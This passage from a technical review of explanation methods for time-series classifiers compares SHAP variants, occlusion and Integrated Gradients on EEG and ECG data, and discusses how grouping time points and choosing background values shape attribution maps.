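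Tau counts a swap between the two least important channels as heavily as one between the top two, so it may overstate the disagreement for a reader who only wants the most important electrodes. For the depressed group, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients both gave high values to electrodes T4, T6, O2 and F4, all on the right side of the head. DeepSHAP did not stand out on another of the study's measures, which compares how much the tops of the lists overlap. It scored 0.349, between permutation at 0.303 and occlusion at 0.428.

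### Why DeepSHAP stands apart

Šarčević and Frid suggest that the methods rest on different assumptions, and that Shapley-based methods model how features cooperate across subsets. This is a doubtful account of DeepSHAP, because the Rescale rule never scores a subset. Integrated Gradients is also related to Shapley values. Chen, Lundberg and Lee note that it approaches the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to players who can join a game gradually. For a single unit like the one in the example, Rescale and Integrated Gradients always give the same result with the same background. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* also found that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients performed alike in tests on EEG networks.

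The background may therefore explain why DeepSHAP's ranking differed. DeepSHAP compared each segment with 40 real ones, whereas occlusion used zeros, and the choice of replacement can change a map considerably. But real replacement values alone are not enough to make a method's ranking differ, because permutation also substitutes values from other segments and its ranking nearly matched that of Integrated Gradients. Real values may still have a different effect when they replace the whole segment than when they replace one channel at a time.

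An unlucky random draw of the 40 segments is a less likely cause. Each of the five networks had its own draw, so if luck were the cause, DeepSHAP's results should vary more between networks than those of the other methods. DeepSHAP's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.578, only slightly above the range of 0.548 to 0.565 for the other four methods.

DeepSHAP also spread its attribution most evenly over the channels, with a Gini coefficient of 0.185 against 0.216 to 0.234 for the other methods. The coefficient is 0 when all channels have the same value and close to 1 when one channel has all the attribution. Small errors change a ranking more easily when the values are more even, but the difference here is slight. If the values rose in equal steps, neighbouring channels in DeepSHAP's ranking would differ by about 6 per cent of the average value, compared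 with about 7 per cent for the other methods.

The study cannot test two remaining possibilities. The error from Rescale may build up over InceptionTime's six blocks. The methods may also have explained somewhat different sets of segments, because Šarčević and Frid used only correctly classified segments for the Integrated Gradients maps and do not mention this restriction for DeepSHAP.

The study applied all five methods to the same five networks, so differences in training cannot explain any disagreement between the methods. But DeepSHAP differs from the others in both its background and its approximation error, so the study cannot separate their effects. Running DeepSHAP again with a background of zeros would isolate the effect of the background. To check the approximation error, the researchers could treat each of the 19 channels as one player. That gives 524,288 coalitions, few enough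 to compute exact Shapley values for a handful of segments and compare them with DeepSHAP's.

### What agreement between methods is worth

The four methods that disagree with DeepSHAP are not independent of one another, which weakens the case against it. GradCAM locates activity in time but cannot distinguish electrodes, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient. The channel ranking attributed to GradCAM therefore depends on a close relative of Integrated Gradients. With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies the input by the average gradient along the straight line from zero to the input, while Input×Gradient uses the gradient at the input itself. We can therefore learn little about the network from a tau of 0.93 between the two rankings. Both methods also assign zero to any time point where the voltage is exactly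 zero, even if the network responds to the signal crossing zero there.

The consensus ranking that the researchers built from all five methods, with T6 and O2 at the top, has the same problem, because it in effect counts related methods several times. The method that disagrees with the others could even be the better guide. *Inferring Arm Movement Direction from EEG Signals Using Explainable Deep Learning* uses DeepLIFT, the basis of DeepSHAP, because a recent benchmark had found DeepLIFT the most effective method for EEG.

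Methods can also agree because they are all faithful to a network that has learned the wrong thing. Suffian, Mammone and colleagues (2026), in *EEGDecoder-x*, trained a network to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease and healthy controls, with 12 people in each group. Gradient and occlusion maps ranked the channels similarly, with a median correlation of 0.59 for each of the two diseases and 0.31 for the controls. This agreement does not reduce the risk of a "Clever Hans" effect, in which a model gets the right answers from irrelevant cues, although the researchers argue that it does. If the network relied on a recording artefact, two faithful methods would both point to it. The median age was 79 for the Alzheimer's patients and 61 for the controls, so the network may have learned signs of age, and the maps would agree just as well.

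Disagreement does not prove error either. Exact occlusion and exact Shapley values differ on the OR classifier, and both are correct because they answer different questions. In practice, people seldom have a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate online study of 24 data scientists, 86 per cent of responses came from people who either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Most of the interviewees counted opposite signs for an important feature as a disagreement. The depression study could not have detected this kind of disagreement, because it had already removed the signs.

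### Comparing a map with a known brain response

Outside evidence can help test explanations when agreement between the explanation methods cannot. *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)* (Sylvester, Sagehorn and colleagues, 2024) uses a task for which psychologists already know roughly when and where the brain responds. Seeing a face produces a negative voltage, the N170, 130 to 200 milliseconds later, and it is strongest at electrodes on the sides of the back of the head.

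Twenty-six people looked at normal, blurred and scrambled faces, 60 of each, while 128 electrodes recorded their EEG. A convolutional network was trained to identify the type of picture from the 1.5 seconds of EEG after it appeared. Its accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Sylvester and colleagues then computed SHAP values with a gradient-based method rather than DeepSHAP, and averaged the absolute values as Šarčević and Frid did. However, Sylvester and colleagues could keep the time axis because every recording starts when the picture appears, so time point 80, for example, is about 155 milliseconds after the picture in every trial.

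The SHAP values peaked at 148 milliseconds for blurred faces, 156 for scrambled faces and 162 for normal ones. All three peaks are within the N170's time range, which takes up less than 5 per cent of the recording. Normal faces had a second, slightly higher peak at 293 milliseconds.

The location fits less well. The most important electrodes were in the middle of the back of the head and somewhat to the right, but researchers usually leave midline electrodes out of N170 studies because the difference between faces and other objects is smaller there. The network may have been using an earlier visual response to the pictures themselves, since blurring removes fine detail. A conventional analysis of the same data also found no difference in N170 strength between normal and scrambled faces (p = 0.995), so a network that tells those two apart must be using something besides N170 strength.

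Sylvester and colleagues read the SHAP values as measurements of the brain. They write that a peak twice as high marks a component twice as important for the mental process. They also infer from the lower early peak for normal faces that the N170 may reflect a decision that something is not a face. The values support only the narrower claim that this network's score for "face" depended less on that part of the signal than its scores for the other two classes did.

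Explanation maps that agree better with brain research can be less faithful to the network. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) trained networks on three sets of brain scans and compared the explanations with a standard statistical analysis and a synthesis of 13,459 publications. They also removed the regions that each method ranked highest and recorded how soon the network's accuracy fell to chance. DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients identified the regions the networks relied on better than simple gradient methods did, but their maps matched the statistical analysis and the publications less well. One likely reason is that a statistical analysis tests each region separately and finds all those that respond to faces, for example, while a network can ignore a region that duplicates information from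 another.

### What the network uses and what marks the illness

Šarčević and Frid point out that no EEG marker of depression is generally accepted, so there is nothing like the N170 to check their maps against. They describe the maps as exploratory, and add that the emphasis on the right frontal and rear electrodes is broadly consistent with earlier research. However, that research reports changes in many regions and frequencies, so a wide range of maps would have been consistent with it.

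Even a perfectly faithful map would only identify the channels the network relies on. If the groups also differ in other ways, a network can tell patients from volunteers without using a biomarker, which is a property of the illness. Mulc, Vukojevic and colleagues, who collected the recordings, accepted only volunteers who took no psychiatric drugs. In *Opportunities and Challenges for Clinical Practice in Detecting Depression Using EEG* (2025), they name drug treatment among the most important confounding factors in the patient data. The average age of the men was 45 among the patients and 36 among the volunteers, while the women's averages were within a year of each other.

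If T6 has a high attribution because a common antidepressant changes the signal there, the map correctly shows what the network relies on but is misleading about depression. Splitting the data by person doesn't prevent this, because the patients in the test group take drugs too. The split does ensure that the accuracy of 0.914 holds for new people from the same hospital, but it may not hold for patients who have not yet started treatment, for whom a diagnostic test would be most useful.

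The existing recordings allow some checks. If age is responsible, the network should misclassify older healthy men as depressed more often than younger ones, and its accuracy should be lower among the women. If the hospital's records list each patient's drugs, the researchers could compare the scores of treated and untreated patients with similar symptoms.

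## Grouping time points so that Shapley values can be computed

The exact Shapley formula requires a score for every coalition of players, and each additional player doubles the number of coalitions. With ten segments as players, there are 1,024 coalitions, which most classifiers can score quickly. Each series in GunPoint, a small, widely used dataset of hand movements, has only 150 time points, but treating each point as a player produces about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ coalitions. At a billion classifier runs per second, scoring them all would take about 4.5 × 10²⁸ years.

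Sampling avoids most of the model runs needed for exact Shapley values, but single time points are still poorly suited as players. Neighbouring measurements largely duplicate each other, so the formula splits the credit for one heartbeat into dozens of tiny values that sampling errors can easily exceed. Grouping time points helps reduce both the number of runs and this splitting of credit. But the Shapley values then belong to the groups, and each way of grouping defines a different game.

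### Fixed, sliding and dynamic windows

*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2023) proposes three ways of grouping neighbouring time points into windows. One of the networks it explains uses the first five days of hospital records to predict how well a patient with a head injury will have recovered after six months. Each record has 62 variables with 120 hourly values each, or 7,440 numbers.

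Stationary WindowSHAP cuts every variable's series into windows of equal length. Ten-hour windows left 12 × 62 = 744 players and reduced the computing time by 80 per cent compared with KernelSHAP on single values. But 744 players can form 2⁷⁴⁴ coalitions, so the method still has to estimate the Shapley values with KernelSHAP. Fixed boundaries can also split a pattern between two windows. If the classifier needs the whole pattern, neither half contributes anything alone, and each window gets only half of the credit.

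Sliding WindowSHAP moves a single window along the series. At each position, it splits each variable into two players, the time points inside the window and those outside, and keeps the Shapley value of the inside player. This still leaves 124 players at each position for the head-injury records, but only two for a series with one channel.

Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with each variable's whole series as one window. It computes each window's Shapley value, halves every window whose value exceeds a threshold, and repeats this until no value exceeds the threshold or the number of windows reaches a maximum. Unimportant stretches therefore stay in long windows. In one explanation of a predicted death in intensive care, the method split the patient's heart rate into two windows. The first half of the 48 hours counted towards survival, and the second half, when the heart was beating faster, counted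 towards death. KernelSHAP scattered positive and negative values over the same period.

Like TimeSHAP's pruning, the cutting rule can miss opposite effects within a window because they cancel out. With a single channel, the value of the first window is the series' score minus the background's score. If the early part of the series adds 0.3 and the late part subtracts 0.3, that value is zero and the method stops before its first cut. The published pseudocode also compares the signed value with the threshold, so it never cuts a window that strongly lowers the score. Nayebi and colleagues regard cancellation within a window as evidence that the window is insignificant. This is reasonable if the opposite values are sampling errors, but not if the classifier responds to both parts. They acknowledge that one threshold cannot suit every patient, since the values add up to a different total for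 each.

KernelSHAP performed best in only one of their six perturbation tests, and only narrowly. The comparison somewhat favours the windowed methods, because the researchers searched for the best window settings and KernelSHAP had none to tune.

### A window and everything outside it

In 2025, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP*, turned the sliding method for a single channel into a direct formula. The formula is the one TimeSHAP uses when it prunes old events, with the window W and the rest of the series R as the two players. It averages what W adds when it arrives first and what it adds when it arrives last:

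$$\phi_W=\tfrac12\bigl[v(W)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(x)-v(R)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the rise in the score from showing only the window, with background values everywhere else. The second is the drop in the score from hiding the window, which is the window's occlusion value.

In the earlier example with three segments, the OR classifier needed a spike in A or B and the AND classifier needed both. For segment A, the formula gives:

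| Classifier | Rise from showing only A | Drop from hiding A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| AND | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

B gets the same values and C gets 0, so the averages match the Shapley values for three players. Unlike the Shapley values, the two columns before the average also distinguish the classifiers. A large rise with no drop indicates redundant evidence, and a large drop with no rise indicates evidence that works only in combination. TSHAP already computes both numbers, so plotting them separately would require no more runs of the classifier.

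TSHAP needs two new classifier runs per background series at each window position, twice as many as occlusion. Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested it on artificial series of 200 time points, with a window of 20, a stride of 5 and 30 background series. This gives 37 window positions and about 2,250 runs per explanation, compared with about 31,000 for exact Shapley values on ten fixed segments. TSHAP explained 30 series in 6 seconds, while sliding WindowSHAP took 9 seconds and stationary WindowSHAP took 534.

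### Exact values for a different game

Each TSHAP value is an exact Shapley value, as the phrase "exact SHAP" in the paper's title indicates, but of a two-player game specific to one window. Efficiency therefore guarantees that the values of a window and its surroundings add up to the difference from the background, but it does not constrain the sum over several windows.

Suppose each of three segments contains a spike, and the classifier returns 0.9 if it finds enough spikes and 0.1 otherwise. The background has none. The results depend on how many spikes are enough:

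| Spikes needed | TSHAP value of each segment | Sum | Shapley value of each segment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.8 |

If the classifier needs two spikes, the TSHAP map is blank. One spike alone does not raise the score, and hiding one of the three leaves the two that the classifier needs. A spike changes the score only when exactly one other is visible, and TSHAP never scores such a coalition. Likewise, TSHAP would produce a blank map for a heart-rhythm classifier that needs two abnormal beats if the recording has three or more and the window covers one beat at a time.

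The formula agrees with the ordinary Shapley values when segments interact only in pairs, as A and B do under OR and AND. When more than two segments interact, the values can be far off even if their ranking is right. If a recording has ten similar heartbeats and any one of them is enough for a score of 0.9, TSHAP gives each beat 0.4, while the Shapley value is 0.08. The ten TSHAP values add up to 4, five times the difference they are supposed to explain, so they can't be read as shares of the score.

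### Averaging overlapping windows

Most time points lie in several windows. TSHAP divides each window's value by the window length $\ell$, then averages over the set $W_i$ of windows that contain time point i:

$$a_i=\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w\in W_i}\frac{\phi_w}{\ell}.$$

When the stride is longer than one time point, the method fills in the values of the skipped windows by interpolation.

As in an occlusion map, the averaging spreads credit to time points that had no effect. Suppose a spike at a single time point accounts for 0.8 of the score, and a window of ten time points moves one point at a time. Each of the ten windows that contain the spike has a value of 0.8, or 0.08 per time point. The spike lies only in these windows, so it averages 0.08. Each immediate neighbour lies in nine of them and one window without the spike, so it averages 0.072. A time point five steps away averages 0.04.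 The map adds up to 0.8, but the spike gets a tenth of that, and 18 irrelevant time points share the rest.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim noticed this smearing and added a second version, TSHAP-ROI (for "regions of interest"). It drops every window whose value is less than a tenth of the largest, merges the remaining neighbouring windows into regions, and computes a new two-player value for each region. On their artificial series, the share of highlighted time points that were important rose from 49 to 95 per cent, but the share of important time points that were highlighted fell from 98 to 78 per cent. The rise to 95 per cent slightly overstates the improvement, because the test counted every time point with a nonzero value as highlighted.

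### Where to put the boundaries

Equal windows ignore the shape of the signal, so a method that cuts where the signal changes might produce better maps. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares equal-length windows with seven such methods. ClaSP, for example, trains a simple classifier at each possible cut to distinguish the stretches on either side, and cuts where the classifier does this best. Greedy Gaussian segmentation looks for cuts that let a separate bell curve describe the values in each segment.

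The researchers used five datasets, from GunPoint to star brightness recordings of 4,767 time points each, and four classifiers: a convolutional network, a random forest, and two fast methods, MiniRocket and QUANT. They estimated the segments' Shapley values by sampling and graded the maps with perturbation tests. For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the segmentation method made almost no difference to the grades. Dividing the series into segments of equal length usually did as well as the other methods or better, and it takes no computation.

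The convolutional network on the star data was an exception. Three of the methods, including Greedy Gaussian, cut these series into a mix of very long and very short segments. Their maps did worse than the others in one version of the perturbation test and better in another, so neither kind of boundary was clearly better.

Papadeas and colleagues attribute the general lack of difference partly to the methods often producing similar segments. The study is therefore good evidence against using a change-detection algorithm, but weaker evidence that boundaries do not matter. All seven methods also use only the signal to place boundaries, and a change in a patient's trace need not coincide with the beginning or end of anything the classifier uses.

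They also conclude that the number of segments affects the quality of a map more than the segmentation method does. This is plausible, since a few long segments cannot locate a short pattern, while many short ones break it up and make the Shapley values harder to estimate. But the paper reports its results by method, dataset, classifier and background, not by number of segments, so it doesn't help an analyst choose that number.

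### Dividing a segment's value by its length

Plots and perturbation tests need a number for each time point, and the simplest solution is to copy the segment's value to every time point in it. This favours long segments. If a segment of 10 time points has a value of 0.3 and a segment of 100 has a value of 0.4, each time point in the longer segment gets 0.4 and each one in the shorter segment gets only 0.3.

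| | 10-point segment | 100-point segment | Sum over all time points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment's value | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| Copied to each time point | 0.3 | 0.4 | 43 |
| Divided by length | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.7 |

With copied values, the map adds up to 43 instead of 0.7, and the time points are ranked wrongly. A test that removes the ten highest-ranked time points would remove a tenth of the long segment, which might barely affect the score. If the values are divided instead, the same test removes the whole short segment, whose Shapley value is 0.3.

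Papadeas and colleagues present dividing each segment's value by its length as a new technique, although the formula for WindowSHAP already included this step. Their contribution was to measure its effect. The division improved the grades of methods that produce uneven segments, such as ClaSP and Greedy Gaussian. It made very little difference for segments of equal length, because it divides all their values by nearly the same number.

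Dividing a segment's value equally among its points is accurate only if the evidence is spread evenly over the segment. If the 0.4 in the long segment comes from a single spike, the spike gets 0.004, like every other point there, and ranks below every point in the short segment. No rule for dividing the value can recover the spike's position, because the classifier never ran with only part of the segment visible.

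### Grouping channels as well as time

The number of players grows again when a series has several channels. Ten segments on each of an ECG's 12 leads make 120 players, too many for the exact formula. One option is to treat each channel's whole history as one player, which loses information about timing. *ShaTS* (2025) does this for a system that detects anomalies in industrial equipment. It computes 44 values, one for each sensor or actuator, however long the history is. Its computing time therefore stayed almost constant as the history grew, whereas computing separate SHAP values and adding them up for each device soon took more than a second. But 44 players form about 18 trillion coalitions, so the method also has to sample coalitions, and its test used 2,000 of them.

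*GroupSegment-SHAP* keeps the timing and forms blocks of channels and time in two steps. It first measures how strongly the channels in each pair depend on each other in the training data, using a statistic that also detects non-linear relations, and groups those that depend on each other most. Then, for each group in the series to be explained, it looks for time points where the distribution of the values changes. It cuts there only if the change is larger than randomly reshuffling the values would normally produce.

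For ten-second ECGs with 1,000 time points per lead, the first step sorted the 12 leads into eight groups. Four leads stayed single and the others formed pairs, such as V2 and V3, which are neighbouring electrodes on the chest. The second step reduced the 12,000 separate values to about 32 blocks on average. That many blocks can still form more than four billion coalitions, so the method uses Shapley value sampling, which takes about 1,600 runs of the classifier for fifty random orders.

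The paper also tested the two steps separately on a network that forecasts the load on an electrical transformer. The numbers are the increases in forecast error after the researchers removed the values that each version ranked highest, so higher is better.

| Channels | Cuts at changes in the signal | Same number of equal segments |
|---|---|---|
| grouped | 25.9 | 23.3 |
| separate | 18.2 | 20.8 |

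Grouping the channels helped with both kinds of segment. Cutting at changes did better than equal segments when the channels were grouped but worse when they were separate, in line with what Papadeas and colleagues found. These results come from one network on one dataset, but they suggest that most of the method's advantage here comes from the channel groups.

The results are estimates of the blocks' Shapley values. In each random order, the contributions add up to the whole difference between the classifier's outputs for the intact series and the background, so the estimates satisfy efficiency however few orders the program draws, and only the division among the blocks is uncertain. Within a block, the map gives V2 and V3 the same value, so it can't rank one lead above the other. The method also makes new cuts for each recording, so "the second block of V2 and V3" can cover different seconds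 in two patients, which makes the blocks unsuitable for a global ranking.

### Learned shapes as players

In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue against equal segments because they can split a meaningful pattern or merge it with something unrelated. Their method uses shapelets, which are short shapes that are typical of the data and help to distinguish the classes. A separate network learns a small set of shapelets from the training examples, with penalties that make each one resemble real stretches of signal and keep them different from one another. To explain a series, the method slides each shapelet along it and computes how closely the shapelet matches the signal at each position. The stretch where a shapelet's match exceeds a threshold becomes a player.

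On two real datasets, replacing these stretches with equal segments made the maps do worse in a perturbation test. This does not contradict the study by Papadeas and colleagues, because none of its seven alternatives to equal lengths used class information. But the shapes are learned from the true classes of the training examples, not from the scores of the classifier being explained. If that classifier relies on something that matches none of the learned shapes, no player will contain it and the map cannot show it.

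Huang and colleagues give the full Shapley formula, then save computation by using only coalitions of segments that are directly or indirectly connected in time to the one being valued. If this means that the visible segments must form an unbroken run, segment A in the OR example loses the coalition that contains only C, because B separates A from C. A's remaining contributions are 0.8 to the empty coalition, 0 to B, and 0 to B and C together. If the method averages these equally, A's value is 0.27. B is next to both other segments, so it keeps all four of its coalitions and its value of 0.4.

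| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, OR rule | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Connected coalitions only, OR rule | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Shapley, AND rule | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Connected coalitions only, AND rule | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.93 |

A and B play the same part in both classifiers, but now get different values because one of them is at the end of the series. The restriction breaks symmetry and efficiency, the properties that justify using the Shapley formula. Unlike the noise in random sampling, the resulting error will not shrink with more runs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the restricted average only approximates the full one. Their argument that the values measure a segment's causal effect on the classifier's output also holds exactly only if the method uses every coalition.

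A successor, *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026), again uses all coalitions. It also accounts for the fact that the same shape can mean different things in different recordings, as a spike in a heart trace may during exercise and at rest. The method computes a summary of the whole series and uses it to strengthen or weaken each shape's match before applying the threshold. The stretches that pass become the players, and the Shapley formula covers all their coalitions, which is feasible as long as there are few players. The rest of the series stays visible, so the values add up to the change in the score from hiding every chosen stretch at once.

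The values in the finished map no longer add up to that sum. Zhang and colleagues take absolute values, give each time point the largest value of any stretch that contains it, and rescale the map so that its highest point is 1. They do not divide by length, so a long stretch can rank above a short one that has a larger value per time point. Because of the rescaling, a series in which no stretch affects the score by more than 0.02 can produce a map as vivid as that of a series in which a single stretch decides the class.

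## Choosing what replaces the hidden input

Software for SHAP and occlusion often replaces hidden values with zeros by default, on the assumption that zero stands for missing information. Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested this assumption in their TSHAP paper. They trained ROCKET classifiers on 49 two-class datasets, then gave each classifier a series of all zeros. A classifier with no information should give each class a probability near 0.5, but 42 of the 49 were more than 95 per cent confident of one class.

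The way ROCKET works suggests a reason. It slides thousands of short random templates along the series, adds a constant to each match value, and records the share of positions where the result is positive. On a line of zeros, the result is just the constant at every position, so each share is either 0 or 1. Real series mostly give shares in between. The zero series is therefore unlike the training data, and the classifier may give it an extreme score.

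For SHAP, the score of the zero series is the starting point v(∅). If that score is 0.97 for the class "abnormal", the SHAP values of an abnormal recording that also scores 0.97 add up to zero, however much evidence of abnormality the recording contains. Occlusion inserts a flat stretch into every altered copy, but never runs the classifier on an entirely flat series. If hiding a stretch removes evidence worth 0.3 and the flat line adds evidence worth 0.2, the occlusion value is only 0.1. The experiment is weaker evidence against using zeros in occlusion than in SHAP, because a classifier can be certain about a flat series and still hardly react to a short flat stretch.

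### One prediction, three backgrounds

Even a background that the classifier handles sensibly affects the map. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use linear models to show how. If the replacement values do not depend on the visible ones, the SHAP value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average in the background.

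Suppose a model scores a patient's risk from the average heart rate in the first and second halves of the night. It multiplies the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.02, adds the results and subtracts 1.6. A patient who averages 80 and then 70 beats per minute scores 0.6.

| Background | Its heart rates | First half | Second half | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy sleepers | 60, 60 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
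| Other patients on the ward | 70, 85 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Zeros | 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The second half of the night raises the patient's predicted risk compared with healthy sleepers and lowers it compared with the ward. Both maps are correct, because 70 beats per minute is fast for a healthy sleeper and slow for a patient on the ward. The last row compares the patient with someone whose heart rate is zero. Occlusion gives the same values as SHAP in each row, because a linear model has no interactions.

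### Backgrounds near the decision boundary

For classifiers with two classes, Le Nguyen and Ifrim propose choosing a background whose average score is close to 0.5. The SHAP values then explain why the classifier chose one class over the other. For example, if the background averages 0.5 and a recording scores 0.9, the SHAP values of the recording's parts add up to 0.4.

They tested the rule on their artificial series, which are flat except for two bursts of a regular wave. They used a simple program in place of a trained classifier. It counts the cycles in each burst, adds the two frequencies and outputs "positive" if the sum exceeds 60. They defined the true contribution of each burst as its frequency minus 30. The last column below shows the cosine similarity between the TSHAP maps and these true contributions, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite maps.

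| Background | Average probability of its predicted class | Similarity to the true contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Centroid | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Balanced centroid | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| All 30 training series | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| A series on the decision boundary | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The centroid is the average of all the training series at each time point. The balanced centroid is the average of the class averages, so a common class does not outweigh a rare one. If 90 normal recordings have the value 0 at some time point and 10 abnormal ones have the value 1, the centroid there is 0.1 and the balanced centroid is 0.5.

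The two backgrounds closest to 0.5 gave the best maps, but closeness to 0.5 explains only part of the differences in the table. The program was practically certain about the other three backgrounds, yet the similarities for their maps range from −0.17 to 0.71. The test also favours the boundary series, because the true contributions are differences from 30, the frequency of both bursts in that series. In another test, the program returned the sum of the frequencies instead of a class, and the true contributions were differences from zero. TSHAP reached a similarity of 0.92 there with the zero background. Zeros are a good background for explaining how the series differs from a flat line.

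A single average series often fails the 0.5 rule, because the classifier's score for that series can differ from its average score over the individual recordings. If half the recordings have a spike at time point 40 and the other half at time point 60, their average has two spikes of half the height, a shape that occurs in neither class. On five real datasets, Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that neither zeros nor either kind of centroid met the rule, so they used the whole training set, which takes more computation. On the artificial data, the total time was six seconds with all 30 background series and less than a tenth of a second with one.

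A training set's average score can also be 0.5 when none of its series scores near 0.5. If half the series score 1 and half score 0, a recording that scores 0.95 differs by −0.05 from the first half and by 0.95 from the second. The average difference is 0.45, due mainly to the comparison with the opposite class.

The boundary that matters may be a probability other than 0.5. A hospital alarm might sound at 0.2, for example, and a nurse would want to know why a patient's predicted probability crossed that threshold. For models that predict a quantity, Le Nguyen and Ifrim let the user set a reference value, then select training series whose predictions are close to it. The same approach would work for the alarm, using training series that score about 0.2.

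*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* uses a background built from class prototypes. The prototype of a class c is the average of its training series $D_c$, and the background is the average of the prototypes of all the classes C:

$$b=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}x .$$

This is the balanced centroid under another name. The paper compares it with zeros by using the attribution maps to choose which channels to keep for training other classifiers. In artificial data with 20 informative and 20 uninformative channels, the maps led to these choices:

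| Method | Informative channels kept, zeros | Informative channels kept, prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one channel at a time | 4 | 19 |
| Shapley value sampling | 2 | 9 |

No version kept an uninformative channel. The number of channels kept also depends on an automatic cut-off in the ranking, so a version that kept only four may still have ranked all 20 informative channels at the top.

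On four real datasets with many channels, the advantage disappeared. Using prototypes instead of zeros raised the average accuracy of the retrained classifiers from 0.666 to 0.692 when the channels were selected using Shapley values, but lowered it from 0.689 to 0.665 when they were selected using occlusion. On five datasets of long single-channel recordings, prototypes did better with both methods. Accuracy after retraining is an indirect test, since it measures whether the kept data are useful to other classifiers, not whether the map describes the classifier it explains.

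### Zeros or the average series

Papadeas and colleagues compared zeros with the average training series in their study of segmentation. The choice made little difference to the quality of the maps for most combinations of dataset and classifier. They examined three exceptions more closely with two perturbation tests. AUC Difference replaces the highest-ranked time points with values from the average series of another class, and also runs in reverse, restoring the original values step by step. InterpretTime has four versions, which replace the highest-ranked points with random or average values.

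| Classifier and data | Better background by AUC Difference | Better background by InterpretTime |
|---|---|---|
| MiniRocket, hand movements (GunPoint) | average | zeros |
| MiniRocket, a weightlifting exercise | average | zeros in two versions, average in two |
| Convolutional network, star brightness | little difference | zeros in one version, average in one, little difference in two |

On the hand movements, the tests gave opposite results about which background was better. When InterpretTime altered the series according to the maps made with the average background, the classifier's accuracy dipped slightly and then rose again instead of falling to the level of guessing. Papadeas and colleagues attribute the conflict to InterpretTime, which its designers intended for networks trained with added noise. They conclude that the average was better in the few cases with a substantial difference.

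That conclusion depends on AUC Difference being a fair test, and it may favour the average background. AUC Difference is a perturbation test, so it also needs replacement values, which it takes from a class average. A map made with an average background already measures the effect of similar replacements, so it may score well partly because its replacement values resemble the test's.

The small differences elsewhere are easier to explain. When recordings start at arbitrary moments, their peaks and troughs cancel out, so their average is nearly flat. If the analyst has also rescaled every series to a mean of zero, that average is almost identical to the zero background.

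The background also depends on which examples the analyst draws. *GroupSegment-SHAP* tests how much this choice changes the maps, using one series from each of four datasets. The paper explains each series ten times, with a different background set each time, and computes the cosine similarity between the maps. Its own method gave similar maps on all four datasets, and the two methods that use time windows were also fairly stable. TimeSHAP's stability varied between datasets, and KernelSHAP was the most sensitive to the choice of background.

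Four series are too few to rank the methods. The test may also have changed the replacement values very little, since the paper replaces a hidden feature with its mean over the background set. In its other experiments these sets contain up to 3,000 training examples, and the means of ten samples that large would be nearly the same. KernelSHAP estimated a separate value for every cell of the table, so small changes may have affected it more than the methods that use large blocks.

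Another experiment in the paper compares types of replacement. On the transformer data, the method's result in a perturbation test was 4.0 per cent lower with zeros than with means, and 4.8 per cent lower with random noise than with means. The maps were about equally good by this measure, but they may have highlighted different parts of the input.

### Interventional and conditional replacement

So far, the replacement values have not depended on what remains visible. This is called interventional replacement. Conditional replacement instead draws the hidden values from series that agree with the visible part. Let $X$ be a random series from the data. The two coalition scores are

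$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr],$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ stands for an average, and the vertical bar restricts it to series whose visible part matches that of the series being explained. If the features are independent, the restriction changes nothing and the two scores are equal, but neighbouring measurements in a time series are rarely independent.

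Suppose heart rates in two neighbouring minutes both follow a bell curve with an average of 70 beats per minute and the same spread, and their correlation is 0.9. A patient's rate is 110 in the first minute, and the second is hidden. Interventional replacement fills in values that average 70, while conditional replacement fills in values that average 70 + 0.9 × 40 = 106. A typical interventional series therefore drops from 110 to about 70 between the two minutes. Such a drop is very rare in real patients, and the classifier may respond to the drop itself.

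Conditional replacement avoids such series but can give credit to a feature the model ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with two features that are always equal. In an ECG, suppose two neighbouring electrodes both record a spike (1) half of the time and both record none (0) the other half. The classifier returns the value from the first electrode and ignores the second. For a patient with spikes on both, the coalitions have the following values.

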